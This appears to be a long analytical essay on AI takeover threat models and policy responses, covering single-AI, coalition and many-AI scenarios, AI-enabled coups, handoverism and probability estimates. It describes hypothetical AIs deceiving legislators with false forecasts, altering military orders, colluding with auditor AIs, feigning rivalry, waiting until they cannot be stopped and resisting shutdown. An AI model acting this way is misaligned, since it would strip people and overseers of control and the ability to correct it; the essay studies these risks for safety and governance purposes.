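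In Thompson's last case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People then mine just enough zinc for themselves and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that is still in the ground, so it may do better by paying. For example, if delivered zinc is worth 100 to it and spending its time on something else is worth 70, it will pay as long as waiting for delivery doesn't reduce the zinc's value by more than 30 per cent.

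An AI might instead force people to work. Thompson accepts that a patient AI could become a "rational slave-owner", but expects it to provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. People would survive but have no say in how they lived.

Thompson thinks an AI's patience protects people, and he warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire. But in Saklakov's model of shutdown, a patient AI has more reason to attack. Both can be right, because patience restrains an AI that already has power and lives off what people produce, while it can give an AI more reason to attack if people can still switch it off.

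Thompson's main cases all depend on the AI wanting what people produce. He thinks it may, even if it could do every job better, because its time would be worth more on other work. A surgeon who types faster than a secretary still does better to hire one and spend the time operating. But an AI, unlike the surgeon, could make copies of itself to do the extra work. Suppose a person does ten units of work an hour, and a robot that costs $2 an hour does twenty. Nobody would pay the person more than $1 an hour, which might not cover food. People's labour would be worth more than that only while robots and computing power were scarce.

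Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. This would work only if they owned something the AI wanted and could not easily take.

### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs legal rights so that humans and AIs both have more to gain from peace. They start from today's law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company will want to replace a misaligned AI with a better one. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and threatening it with fines or deletion achieves little because it already expects to be replaced.

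They represent the situation with the following pay-offs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

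One remedy is for people to promise not to delete AIs, while still making them work for people. If this gave AIs a payoff of 1,500 and people 3,500, AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000. But the solution is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share. They couldn't give AIs more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 or more they need to make the arrangement worthwhile. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people would give something up by keeping it and could withdraw it later.

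Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce many small deals, such as computing power in return for a new cancer drug. Each deal would benefit both sides, and the deals together would make peace more valuable. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines could begin to deter them.

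Suppose trade adds 250 a year to each side's pay-off, and each side values a year at 90 per cent of the one before. All future trade is worth 2,500, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,500. A surprise attack is still worth only 5,000, so neither side wants to start a war. But each still has to trust the other, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting back than by doing nothing. If the gains from trade fall to 50 a year, peace is worth only 3,500, less than a surprise attack, and each side again has a reason to attack.

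The proposal therefore suits AIs whose capabilities fall within a broad range around human level. Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans", though they expect people to remain useful for longer than many others think. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade disappear as AIs become independent, and so does the reason to respect contracts.

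The rights are also risky, because AIs that can own property might eventually own most of it. Salib and Goldstein consider the related worry that AIs would use their contracts to become more dangerous, but they think the incentives for peace would outweigh that danger. This is a better response to the fear of war than to the fear of gradual disempowerment.

### A law that AIs need for themselves

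The economist Robin Hanson thinks sharing laws with AIs matters more than sharing values with them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), he compares planning for a future with AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mainly about whether the inhabitants will respect their property. If AIs settled disputes with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned, even if they no longer played a central role.

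This kind of protection needs more than one AI. A single AI that ruled everything would have no disputes with equals and so no use for property law, while several AIs that traded with each other would need a way to enforce their agreements. If robbing people made each AI doubt that its own property was safe, the AIs would have a selfish reason to protect people.

AIs might easily protect one another's property and still take people's. Slave-owning societies had detailed property laws for the owners, and colonists who respected each other's land claims often ignored those of the people already living there. People would be safest if the law made it hard to separate their property from that of AIs. If people and AIs owned shares in the same companies, for example, an AI that wanted to cancel the people's shares would have to persuade the other AIs that it would not cancel theirs next.

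A commenter on Hanson's post asked what would happen if AIs wanted to turn everything into paper clips, and argued that a good law would have to prevent any one party from gaining central control. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had no leverage left. If another AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the AIs obey it because of how developers built them, that is already a form of alignment. Rival AIs might also enforce the law purely to protect themselves, but this would protect people only if the AIs couldn't easily write people out of it.

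### The assumptions that divide the two sides

The optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about how long AIs will need people. Thompson's AI wants the zinc that people mine, and Salib and Goldstein's AIs still benefit from trading with them. Mohseni assumes that AIs will eventually be able to do without people. He compares people to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although the animals were as strong as ever. He doesn't prove that AIs will become independent, and he accepts that people might keep finding new tasks. If they do, both sides could go on benefiting under his model.

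They also differ over how much AIs will want. Barnett (2024) shared Salib and Goldstein's paper in a forum post, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and wrote that the paper matched many of his own thoughts. According to Mohseni, Barnett argued in a later essay that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, because satisfying people takes few resources. An AI with a limited goal might lose almost nothing by leaving them what they need.

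A further calculation in Mohseni's model shows how much an AI must care about people to leave them resources. Suppose an independent AI, with nothing to fear from people, can produce 10 units from all the resources. Leaving people a tenth of the resources reduces its output by 1 unit and gives them a well-being of 0.63. The AI gains from doing this only if it puts at least 61 per cent of its weight on people's well-being rather than its own output. If it can produce 1,000 units, leaving them a tenth reduces its output by 100, and the weight has to be at least 99 per cent. But if resources also become 100 times more productive in people's hands, people need only a thousandth for the same well-being, and the minimum falls back to 61 per cent. The exact percentages depend on how well-being is measured against output, but the pattern doesn't. As the AI's potential output grows, moderate concern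 for people is still enough to protect them if the share of resources they need shrinks in proportion.

Thompson and Mohseni disagree partly because they use different standards of success, so both of their models could be right about the same future. Thompson asks whether people avoid losing everything, while Mohseni asks whether they are better off than before AI. If an AI taxed people so heavily that their well-being fell to 62 per cent of what it was, Thompson would say they had avoided catastrophe, but Mohseni would say the relationship had failed.

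Neither standard gives much weight to who is in charge. Mohseni adds a version of his model in which people also value being able to correct the AI. In that version, even an AI with a limited goal has to care about people to accept their oversight, because every correction threatens its goal. The more effective the oversight, the more the AI has to care. In Barnett's scenario, where humans are inexpensive to support, people might therefore keep their homes and incomes but lose control over the AI.

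## How does each scenario shut humans out, and how likely is it?

If one AI seized power, people might know within days. If thousands of competing AIs gradually came to run everything, people might still be arguing decades later about whether they had lost control. In typical cases, the three scenarios differ as follows:

| | Single AI | AI coalition | Many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the big decisions | One AI and its copies | The member AIs, under their agreement | Nobody in particular; they result from competition between AIs |
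| Human offices that survive in name | All or none, whichever suits the AI | Those that suit the members | Nearly all |
| Warning | Perhaps none | Messages between AIs, or an AI that informs on the rest | Many small failures over years |
| Point of no return | When people can no longer switch the AI off | When the members together can resist a shutdown | Often no clear moment, sometimes a crisis |
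| Whether people survive | Depends on one AI's goal | Depends on the deal | Possibly, unless AIs use up what people need |
| Whether people can undo the loss | Only if the AI fails or lets them | Perhaps, if the members fall out | For longest in theory, but at a rising cost |

Whether people survive depends more on the AIs' goals than on how many AIs there are. In the Production Web, competing companies use up people's water and oxygen, but in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, people prosper after three AIs make a deal. Clarke and Martin guess there is perhaps an even chance that the AIs in part 1 of "What failure looks like" would leave some people alone, because those AIs try to score well on many measures of human life and killing everyone would ruin the scores. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", the AIs can fake the measurements more easily, so people are much less likely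 to survive.

A single AI could stop human rebels from ever becoming strong enough to challenge it. The members of a coalition might fight each other after winning and look for human allies, although people could also die in the fighting. In the many-AI scenario, perhaps no AI would be trying to stop humans from regaining power, but Kulveit and colleagues still think the loss could be "effectively irreversible". To regain control, people would need influence over the economy, the state and public opinion, which they would have lost.

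### One budget in three scenarios

Suppose a parliament wants to take $20 billion a year from subsidies for data centres and give it to hospitals.

Under a single AI, the vote might have no effect. An AI that ruled openly could refuse to make the payment. An AI that ruled in secret could write false economic forecasts for members of parliament, so that most of them voted against the plan. They would still give speeches and cast real votes, and they might never find out that they had been deceived. If a suspicious president ordered the army to close the data centres, the AI could change the order before it reached the troops.

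Under a coalition, the result would depend on what the AIs had promised one another. If one AI ran the treasury and another ran the data centres, the treasury's AI might block the payment even if it didn't care about data centres, because it had agreed to protect its partner's computers in return for help elsewhere. Parliament could still decide matters that no coalition member cared about, such as school holiday dates. If the two AIs quarrelled, it might be able to play them off against each other. The president's order would fail as long as the AIs that controlled the army's weapons kept to the deal.

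In the many-AI scenario, nobody would block the vote, and the hospitals would get their money. But AI-run companies would begin moving to countries with larger subsidies, and AIs managing investment funds would ask for higher interest. If the country had to refinance $2 trillion of debt at a rate one percentage point higher, it would pay an extra $20 billion a year, as much as the hospitals had gained. The finance ministry's AI would accurately report that the country couldn't afford the plan, and parliament would reverse it.

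Governments already back down when lenders object. But many of today's lenders invest people's pensions, and companies need healthy workers, so the pressure on governments partly reflects what people need. That would no longer be true if AIs owned the savings and did the work. A president could still send troops to close the data centres, but hospitals and the army's supply system might depend on those data centres.

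Every step in the many-AI scenario looks like ordinary politics, which makes the loss of control hard to prove. One useful test is how much people would have to give up to get their way. They would still be in charge if parliament could keep hospital funding by raising taxes a little, but not if insisting on that funding would leave the country without food or electricity.

### Would people act on a warning?

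In a follow-up to their classification, Clarke and Martin examined what each of the seven takeover stories assumes about society. They asked how strong the pressure to keep using AI would have to be, and whether people could correct an AI's bad behaviour with quick fixes, such as adding sensors or changing what they reward it for.

| Story | Pressure to keep using AI | Warning incidents | Quick fixes |
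|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Matters mainly before release | Few or none | No time for them |
| Flash economy | Strong, because the early benefits are large | Few | Might work, but there is little time |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Strong | Few obvious disasters | Work for a while |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Strong | Many small disasters | Work for a while, but less well |
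| Production Web | Very strong | Obvious signs over several years | Work for a while, but few people try them |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Very strong | Increasingly serious disasters | Rarely work |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | A race for dominance | Not specified | Fail to align the leader in time |

The sudden scenarios require an AI that can seize power from a weak starting point. The slow ones can happen with less capable AIs, because people have already given them factories, money and weapons, but they require people to go on using dangerous systems for years. The proposed reason is competition, which would have to be strongest in the scenarios with the most visible damage. Someone who doubts that companies would keep using AI after a series of disasters should therefore find part 2 of "What failure looks like" less plausible than part 1, in which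 most things seem to be going well.

Quick fixes to AIs are most dangerous when they work only some of the time, because each success makes people more confident and leads them to give AI more responsibility, until they reach a system they can't fix. If the fixes always worked, people could keep correcting AIs as they became more capable, and if they never worked, early AIs would keep failing in public and governments might stop AI development.

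A coalition could survive a fix that dealt with one incident but not its cause, much as OpenAI's agents soon replaced the message board they lost in July 2026.

A lack of warnings also isn't reassuring if the AIs can plan far ahead. In Christiano's story, the collusion between the factory's AI and the auditors' AI comes to light, and people respond. More far-sighted AIs would expect to be caught if they colluded too early, and would wait until nobody could stop them. Even a small disaster that served as a warning, such as an AI adviser misleading a government or automated weapons attacking the wrong city, might make people trust one another less and find it harder to agree on a response.

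An open attack by one AI would be more like a nuclear strike, while a slow loss of control to many AIs would be more like climate change. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because the harm would be immediate and obvious. The response to climate change, which Carlsmith offers as a possible comparison, has been worse. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed about the problem by the 1980s, but emissions continued because the people who profited from them suffered little of the harm. The many-AI scenario may therefore give people the most warning, but they have often failed to act on warnings of this kind.

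### How one scenario can turn into another

In a world with many AIs, one may get far enough ahead to defeat the rest, as in Kokotajlo's story. It might not need a large general lead. An unusually effective way to manipulate people or break into computers could be enough, even if every other AI were just as good at science and business.

Rival AIs can also become allies against humans. Cotra expects companies to train the AIs that run different countries' armies in broadly similar ways, which could give all of these AIs reasons to undermine human control. At first, each AI would guard its own country against the others. But if the AIs found a way to make promises to each other that they could trust, their armies would all be united against humans. People might not notice, because the AIs would have good reason to keep pretending to be rivals.

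A crisis could have a similar effect for a few days without any agreement, as in part 2 of "What failure looks like". The AIs could then go back to competing.

Many AIs could also fail to cooperate at all. In a variation on the Production Web, the companies' AIs constantly try to cheat one another. The fraud leads to physical attacks and then to a war that kills people as a side effect. In another variation, countries build military AIs that faithfully serve their governments but are bad at judging one another's strength. The AIs commit in advance to fighting over valuable resources, and their governments can't call them off. No AI in that story is trying to rule, so better alignment with each government's aims would not be enough to prevent the war.

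Repeated failures could also make a takeover easier. If AI disasters had already damaged the government, the economy and the army, a fairly limited AI might be able to take over. People who ask whether today's institutions could defeat a given AI may be overestimating the institutions it would face.

A coalition can become a single AI by building a joint successor, or return to many rival AIs if its members turn against each other. A single AI can split if its copies develop different goals. But an AI that has defeated everyone else can watch for such changes, while no member of an evenly matched group can easily prevent all the others from changing. Many rival AIs could therefore be the most common starting point but rarely last, unless defence remained much easier than attack.

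### A few people ruling through obedient AI

People could also lose power to other people. Davidson and colleagues point out that an AI-enabled coup would follow almost the same steps as an AI takeover. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power. In a takeover, a misaligned AI acts for itself, while in a coup the AI acts for the small group that controls it.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI would make coups easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to them alone. Someone inside an AI company could build systems that seemed to serve everyone but secretly served one person. A small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy and persuade people.

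A chief executive might tell the company's AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation would then design its successors the same way. A few corrupted models could produce a whole workforce of AIs. If an army bought robots that ran on these AIs, the robots could pass its security tests and still carry out a coup later.

Until now, every would-be dictator has needed a lot of help. To rule much of Europe, Hitler needed millions of people to vote, work and fight for him. A ruler with enough obedient AI could do without them. Strikes would achieve little, and the ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped with the coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore think such a regime could be more stable than any before it.

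Elections could continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Hadshar describes a version where candidates win by offering voters the nicest benefits, and voters are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believes. The hospital budget might fail here too, but a particular person would have stopped it and could change their mind.

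Some people doubt that human takeovers are worth distinguishing from AI takeovers. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about extreme concentrations of power, mentions two of their reasons. The first is that most real cases would involve both humans and AIs seeking power, so nobody could tell at the time who was in charge. The second is that most of the value of the future might be lost either way.

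An AI takeover and a human power grab that uses AI can be hard to tell apart in their early stages. A president who took all advice from one AI might not know which of them was making the decisions. But the difference matters for prevention, because making AIs more obedient reduces the risk of an AI takeover while giving people who plot to seize power a more reliable tool. Audits for hidden loyalties could help with both dangers, since a secret instruction and a secret goal may affect an AI's behaviour in similar ways.

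Extinction is less likely under a human ruler, who needs breathable air and probably wants other people around, than under an AI that wants to cover the Earth in factories. But Davidson has argued that rule by one person might be even worse than rule by AI. Much would depend on the person, though someone willing to seize the world may also be willing to treat its inhabitants cruelly.

A coup could later turn into an AI takeover. A ruler who had replaced every human officer and official with AI would have nobody left to check whether it still obeyed.

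### Handing over control by choice

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue about "handoverism", the view that putting aligned AIs in control may serve people's interests best. As Parekh explains, the essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes this from "successionism", the view that AIs should replace humans as rulers even at humans' expense. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and thinks almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

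Supporters of giving AI control often cite self-driving cars. If AI drivers cause fewer deaths, people have good reason to drive less. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes how supporters extend this argument to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They argue that once AI is clearly better at saving lives, withholding control from it would be irrational or even unethical.

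This is a good argument for tasks like driving, where everyone can count the results, and a city that regretted its self-driving cars could ban them. It is weaker for a national budget. People disagree about what a good budget would achieve, so no statistic can show that an AI's budget is better. An AI in charge of the treasury and the police might also be much harder to remove than self-driving cars.

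Mills reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems in many cases. The company's chief executive, Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). But he has also said that people will want AI to take over life-critical decisions, and has suggested that AIs might one day distribute economic resources.

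In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. However, Amodei's remarks are consistent if he wants AIs to do many more tasks under laws that people can still change. He has said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. But people who delegate enough separate tasks may lose the ability to change the laws, even though nobody proposed giving it up.

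Executives at rival companies publicly objected to handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These companies compete with Anthropic, and Mills reports that some AI leaders fear talk of handover will strengthen the political backlash against AI, so there is reason to judge the companies by what they build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains that most AI companies have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of would be worse or soon fall apart, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

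Many people who expect a handover don't want one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who sees no other option once superintelligence exists, and who prefers a handover to everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude "the silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported, in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*, that he told a Harvard audience people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. People who agree only because they see no alternative have not really chosen freely. Their belief may also help bring the handover about, since few people work to prevent something they consider inevitable.

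Voluntary handover leads to disempowerment only if people can't reverse it. A country that let AI write its budgets but could dismiss the AI at the next election would still govern itself. If the country gave up that right for good and the AI turned out to be misaligned, the AI would already have the power it would otherwise have had to seize.

### What do the estimates measure?

The only survey figures that divide the risk between these stories date from August 2020, when Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved, and to say how it had probably happened. On average, respondents gave 16 per cent to a single superintelligence, 16 per cent to part 2 of "What failure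 looks like", 18 per cent to part 1, 26 per cent to war and misuse together, and 25 per cent to other causes. These figures add up to 101 because of rounding.

The two many-AI stories together got about twice the share of the single-AI one. But if every catastrophe under "other" involved a single AI, that scenario would have 41 per cent against 34 for many AIs. Some respondents described their "other" catastrophes as variations on the named stories. The survey was also carried out more than two years before ChatGPT's release and long before agents could work together for days, so it shows what a group of specialists thought in 2020 rather than what the evidence supports now.

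The newest estimate concerns rule by humans rather than AIs. In November 2026, Torges put the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves national leaders. He thinks the two most likely routes are that a dictatorship gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Torges combined his own intuitive guesses with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, and he gives wide ranges around the results.

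Several of the percentages in this debate look alike but answer different questions:

| Figure | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (survey, 2020) | A single superintelligence caused the catastrophe | AI has caused an existential catastrophe |
| 34% (survey, 2020) | Either part of "What failure looks like" caused it | The same |
| 30% or more (Kokotajlo, 2019) | A project or AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | AI progress speeds up without a sudden jump |
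| About 23% (Torges, 2026) | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers |
| 30–40% (Teslo, 2026) | The share of AI safety people outside the companies who hold some version of handoverism | Nothing; it is a guess about opinions |

To compare the figures, people would first have to estimate how likely the assumptions are, and two people who accept both figures can rank the dangers in opposite orders. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and a 40 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives this century and is obedient. The survey's 16 per cent for a single-AI catastrophe then becomes 1.6 per cent, and Torges's 23 per cent for rule by a few people becomes 9.2 per cent. A more pessimistic person might put the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent and the chance of obedient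 superintelligence at 10 per cent, which would make the single-AI catastrophe 9.6 per cent likely and rule by a few people 2.3 per cent likely.

Better alignment makes AI takeover less likely, but it makes Torges's condition more likely to be met. If the chance of obedient superintelligence rose from 40 to 80 per cent and nothing else changed, the overall chance of rule by a few people would double to 18.4 per cent.

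Even two people who expect exactly the same events could disagree about how likely each scenario is. Suppose both expect that, of 100 possible catastrophes, 20 would begin with one dominant AI, 10 with a coalition and 70 with many AIs, and that in 35 of those 70 one AI would later defeat the others. If one person sorts the catastrophes by how they begin and the other by how they end, the first will give the single-AI scenario 20 per cent and the second at least 55 per cent.

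None of these estimates gives a separate figure for the AI coalition. The survey didn't list it as its own answer, so respondents who expected a coalition could have chosen part 2 of "What failure looks like" or "other". The missing figure is therefore not evidence of how likely a coalition is.

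## Should policy favour one leading AI or many?

A government that fears rule by one AI, or by the company that owns it, has good reason to keep several developers evenly matched. But evenly matched developers have little time to make their systems safe, because whoever stops to fix a problem falls behind. Merging them into one project would ease the race, but everyone would then depend on that project's AI and the people who run it. Cotra sees competition between evenly matched companies as one way to stop a company from becoming as powerful as a state. She accepts that a tighter race leaves less room for safety work, and doubts that anyone could match companies very precisely.

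Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead of China, partly because it could then use some of its lead to work on alignment. A country six months ahead could spend five months checking its AI and still finish first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that the leader would use its time this way. They write that the current US administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment. They also think China is not clearly racing towards superintelligence yet, and that an American sprint could push it to start.

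According to Rendall and colleagues, the race could go wrong in three ways: the United States could lose, the rivalry could lead to war, or AI could escape everyone's control. Racing also takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy. Officials who fear a rival enough might knowingly accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control.

The choice depends on the size of two risks, and nobody knows the real figures. As a made-up example, suppose a race between five companies carries a 40 per cent chance that AI escapes control and, if it doesn't, a 5 per cent chance that a few people use it to seize power. The total danger is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 43 per cent. A single unhurried project might halve the first risk to 20 per cent but raise the second to 25 per cent, for a total of 40 per cent. If the second risk were 30 per cent instead, the total would be 44 per cent,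 and the race would be slightly safer.

### A single project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches people at most mental work. Others want an international monopoly on the most advanced AI research, similar to what the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

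The best argument for a single project is that one careless developer can endanger everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build AI with general abilities, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing an AI that nobody could control, the chance of at least one such release would be 14 per cent with three projects and 64 per cent with twenty.

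The number of AIs could matter even if every AI obeyed its owner. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum essay, describes a world in which many owners have AIs that can improve themselves. Whoever attacks first wins and the losers can't strike back, so every owner has a reason to attack early. After a discussion with readers, the writer concluded that people could survive if no more than a handful of governments controlled such AIs.

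A reader of the essay objected that it contradicts itself. The writer thinks the leader would find it hard to stop others from building AI, but also that the first to attack would win. If attacks are that effective, the leader could use one to stop the others. Both claims could still be true at different times, since an attack that is too difficult for the first AI might be easy for its successors. And a ruthless owner might win by killing millions of people, which a government that only wanted to prevent new AIs would refuse to do.

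*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues against centralisation, partly because a single organisation with supreme power would attract ruthless people and reward them for fighting their way to the top. That organisation could also impose its values on everyone permanently. With all the technology in one place, a single accident or theft could be catastrophic. Fewer outsiders would be testing the AI for signs of deception. The writer represents the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised technology, and admits that having many AIs is dangerous too, since it could bring widespread access to biological weapons and constant attempts at takeover. The essay doesn't show which set of dangers is greater, but its point about testing is strong, because users often find faults that a developer's own testers miss.

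A single project would make a coalition of different AIs less likely, because fewer AIs would exist to form one. But if the project's one AI were misaligned, no equally strong AI could oppose it. A single project also might not stop humans from gradually losing control. If it rented its AI to competing companies, they would still have reason to replace people with it, and they would all be exposed to the same faults.

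### Would a bid for sole control start a war?

A country can create danger before it finishes such a project. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that rivals with nuclear weapons might attack as soon as they believed that one project could take over the world.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

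An international project would give its members less reason to attack, because they would share the results. But they would have to trust its inspectors, and a country that secretly kept its best researchers at home could end up ahead of everyone. A national project is easier to set up but much more likely to provoke a first strike.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. For this to work, each state needs to know how far its rivals have got, and progress in AI is much harder to measure than missiles are to count. The threat also restrains governments rather than AIs. A misaligned AI with copies in several countries could survive an attack on the data centre where it began, and a threat against one country's project would not stop companies everywhere from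 gradually handing decisions over to AI.

### Cotra's two rules

Cotra proposes two rules that would limit a leading company's power without merging it with others. Companies would have to sell any model they used internally to anyone who wanted it. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise.

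The rule on sales would make a hidden lead much harder to build. Competitors could learn from the best model, and governments could use it to check the company that made it. But a company that ran ten million copies itself and sold access to 100,000 copies would still have a hundred times as many AI workers as all its customers combined. The rule could also put dangerous abilities on sale too early. A duty to sell to everyone immediately would have taken away the head start that defenders had with Claude Mythos. Giving defenders access shortly before everyone else would help, but the delay would also give the company time to pull ahead.

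In the many-AI scenario, the same rule might speed up the loss of control. Every company could buy the newest model as soon as its developer began using it, and would have to keep up with competitors that did.

An AI that obeyed the law would refuse to help its developer's chief executive stage a coup. It would also refuse to join other AIs in attacking people, provided it had learned to obey the law and not merely to behave well when watched. Obedience to the law would do less to stop humans from gradually losing control, because companies can legally replace people with AIs and lobby governments. It also protects people only as long as the laws do. One reader of Cotra's essay expects governments to partly or fully nationalise AI companies, which could let a country's leaders decide what its AIs obey. If those leaders could also change the law at will, a law-abiding AI might help them stay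 in power.

Cotra says a third party would have to check that companies followed either rule. Inspectors would need to see which models a company was using internally and test whether any was secretly loyal to someone.

### Making attacks less attractive

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour many AIs, so they look for ways to stop one from disabling the rest. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader wins if its attack takes less time than its rival's lag and defence combined. Human engineers could shorten the defence by finding and fixing a system's weaknesses in advance. These fixes would also make it harder for an AI to attack people.

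Limiting the resources available to AIs might also help. Suppose the leading AI needs 100 days to mount an attack, and a second AI, 51 days behind, needs 50 days to prepare a defence. The defence is ready after 101 days, one day too late. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126, in time to protect the second AI. But this assumes that the shortage doesn't slow the second AI's development. If the lag also grew by half, to 76.5 days, the defence would be ready after 151.5 days, again too late. Limits on computing power therefore have to affect the leader at least as much as those trying to catch up.

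Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it may be easier to change what AIs believe and want. For example, developers could keep each AI unsure whether it is ahead, which favours defence. But Rendall and colleagues warn that uncertainty about strength can cause wars between states, because both sides may expect to win. Uncertainty prevents an attack only if each side takes seriously that it may be weaker. Two overconfident AIs would be more likely to fight if they knew less about each other. Hiding an AI's abilities from its rivals could also make it harder for the public to learn how dangerous it had become.

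Developers could also give AIs goals they can largely achieve without total control, or make them care much less about the distant future. Ruling forever would then be worth little more to them than sharing power now. But in Thompson's economic model, an impatient AI has less reason to leave people enough to keep producing. Heavy penalties for a failed attack, such as exclusion from trade, would avoid this problem, but only if other AIs or governments were strong enough to impose them.

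These measures mainly make it harder for one AI to defeat its rivals, and they could still allow a coalition to form. A comment on *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper, suggests that many AIs might in effect become one if they could make unbreakable agreements. If they agreed to attack humans together, the penalties for attacking one another would not deter them.

### Training AIs differently

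Training AIs differently would make them harder to defeat all at once and less likely to share a hidden fault.

Suppose a company uses one AI to write software and another to look for sabotage, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having learned to hide sabotage. If both came from the same training, they might either both be faulty or both be sound, so the check would fail 10 per cent of the time. If their faults were independent, the check would fail only 1 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one AI was faulty would rise from 10 to 19 per cent. Diversity therefore helps when one honest AI is enough to raise the alarm, but increases the risk when one bad AI is enough to cause a disaster.

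Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are unsure whether more variety would make people safer overall, because a method that aligns one kind of AI might fail on another. They are also unsure about encouraging more projects, which would narrow the gaps between rivals but make it less likely that humanity will agree not to build dangerous AIs or be able to detect them all.

Governments could get some of the benefit without adding developers by using an unrelated AI to check the AI that runs an army or a ministry. Choosing one from a different company wouldn't be enough, because two models may share faults if one was trained on the other's answers. Cotra's rule on sales would make such training easier.

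### Rules for the places where agents meet

Even well-aligned AIs can lose out to others in a badly run market. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare the AIs in such a market to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home a catch. If nobody punishes the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. They want developers to put as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact as into aligning each family of models.

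Suppose a catch is worth $1,000 and inspectors detect one offender in five. Ignoring the warning then remains profitable on average unless the fine is above $5,000. AI agents are also harder to fine, because an agent may own nothing, and its owner can restart it under another name if it gets a bad reputation. Enforcement would therefore require agents to have identities that inspectors could trace to a person or company able to pay.

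The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (2026) summarises a proposal by Virgilio Almeida and two co-authors to spread oversight of AI agents across several centres of authority. No single regulator would then control everything, but agents might seek out whichever is most lenient.

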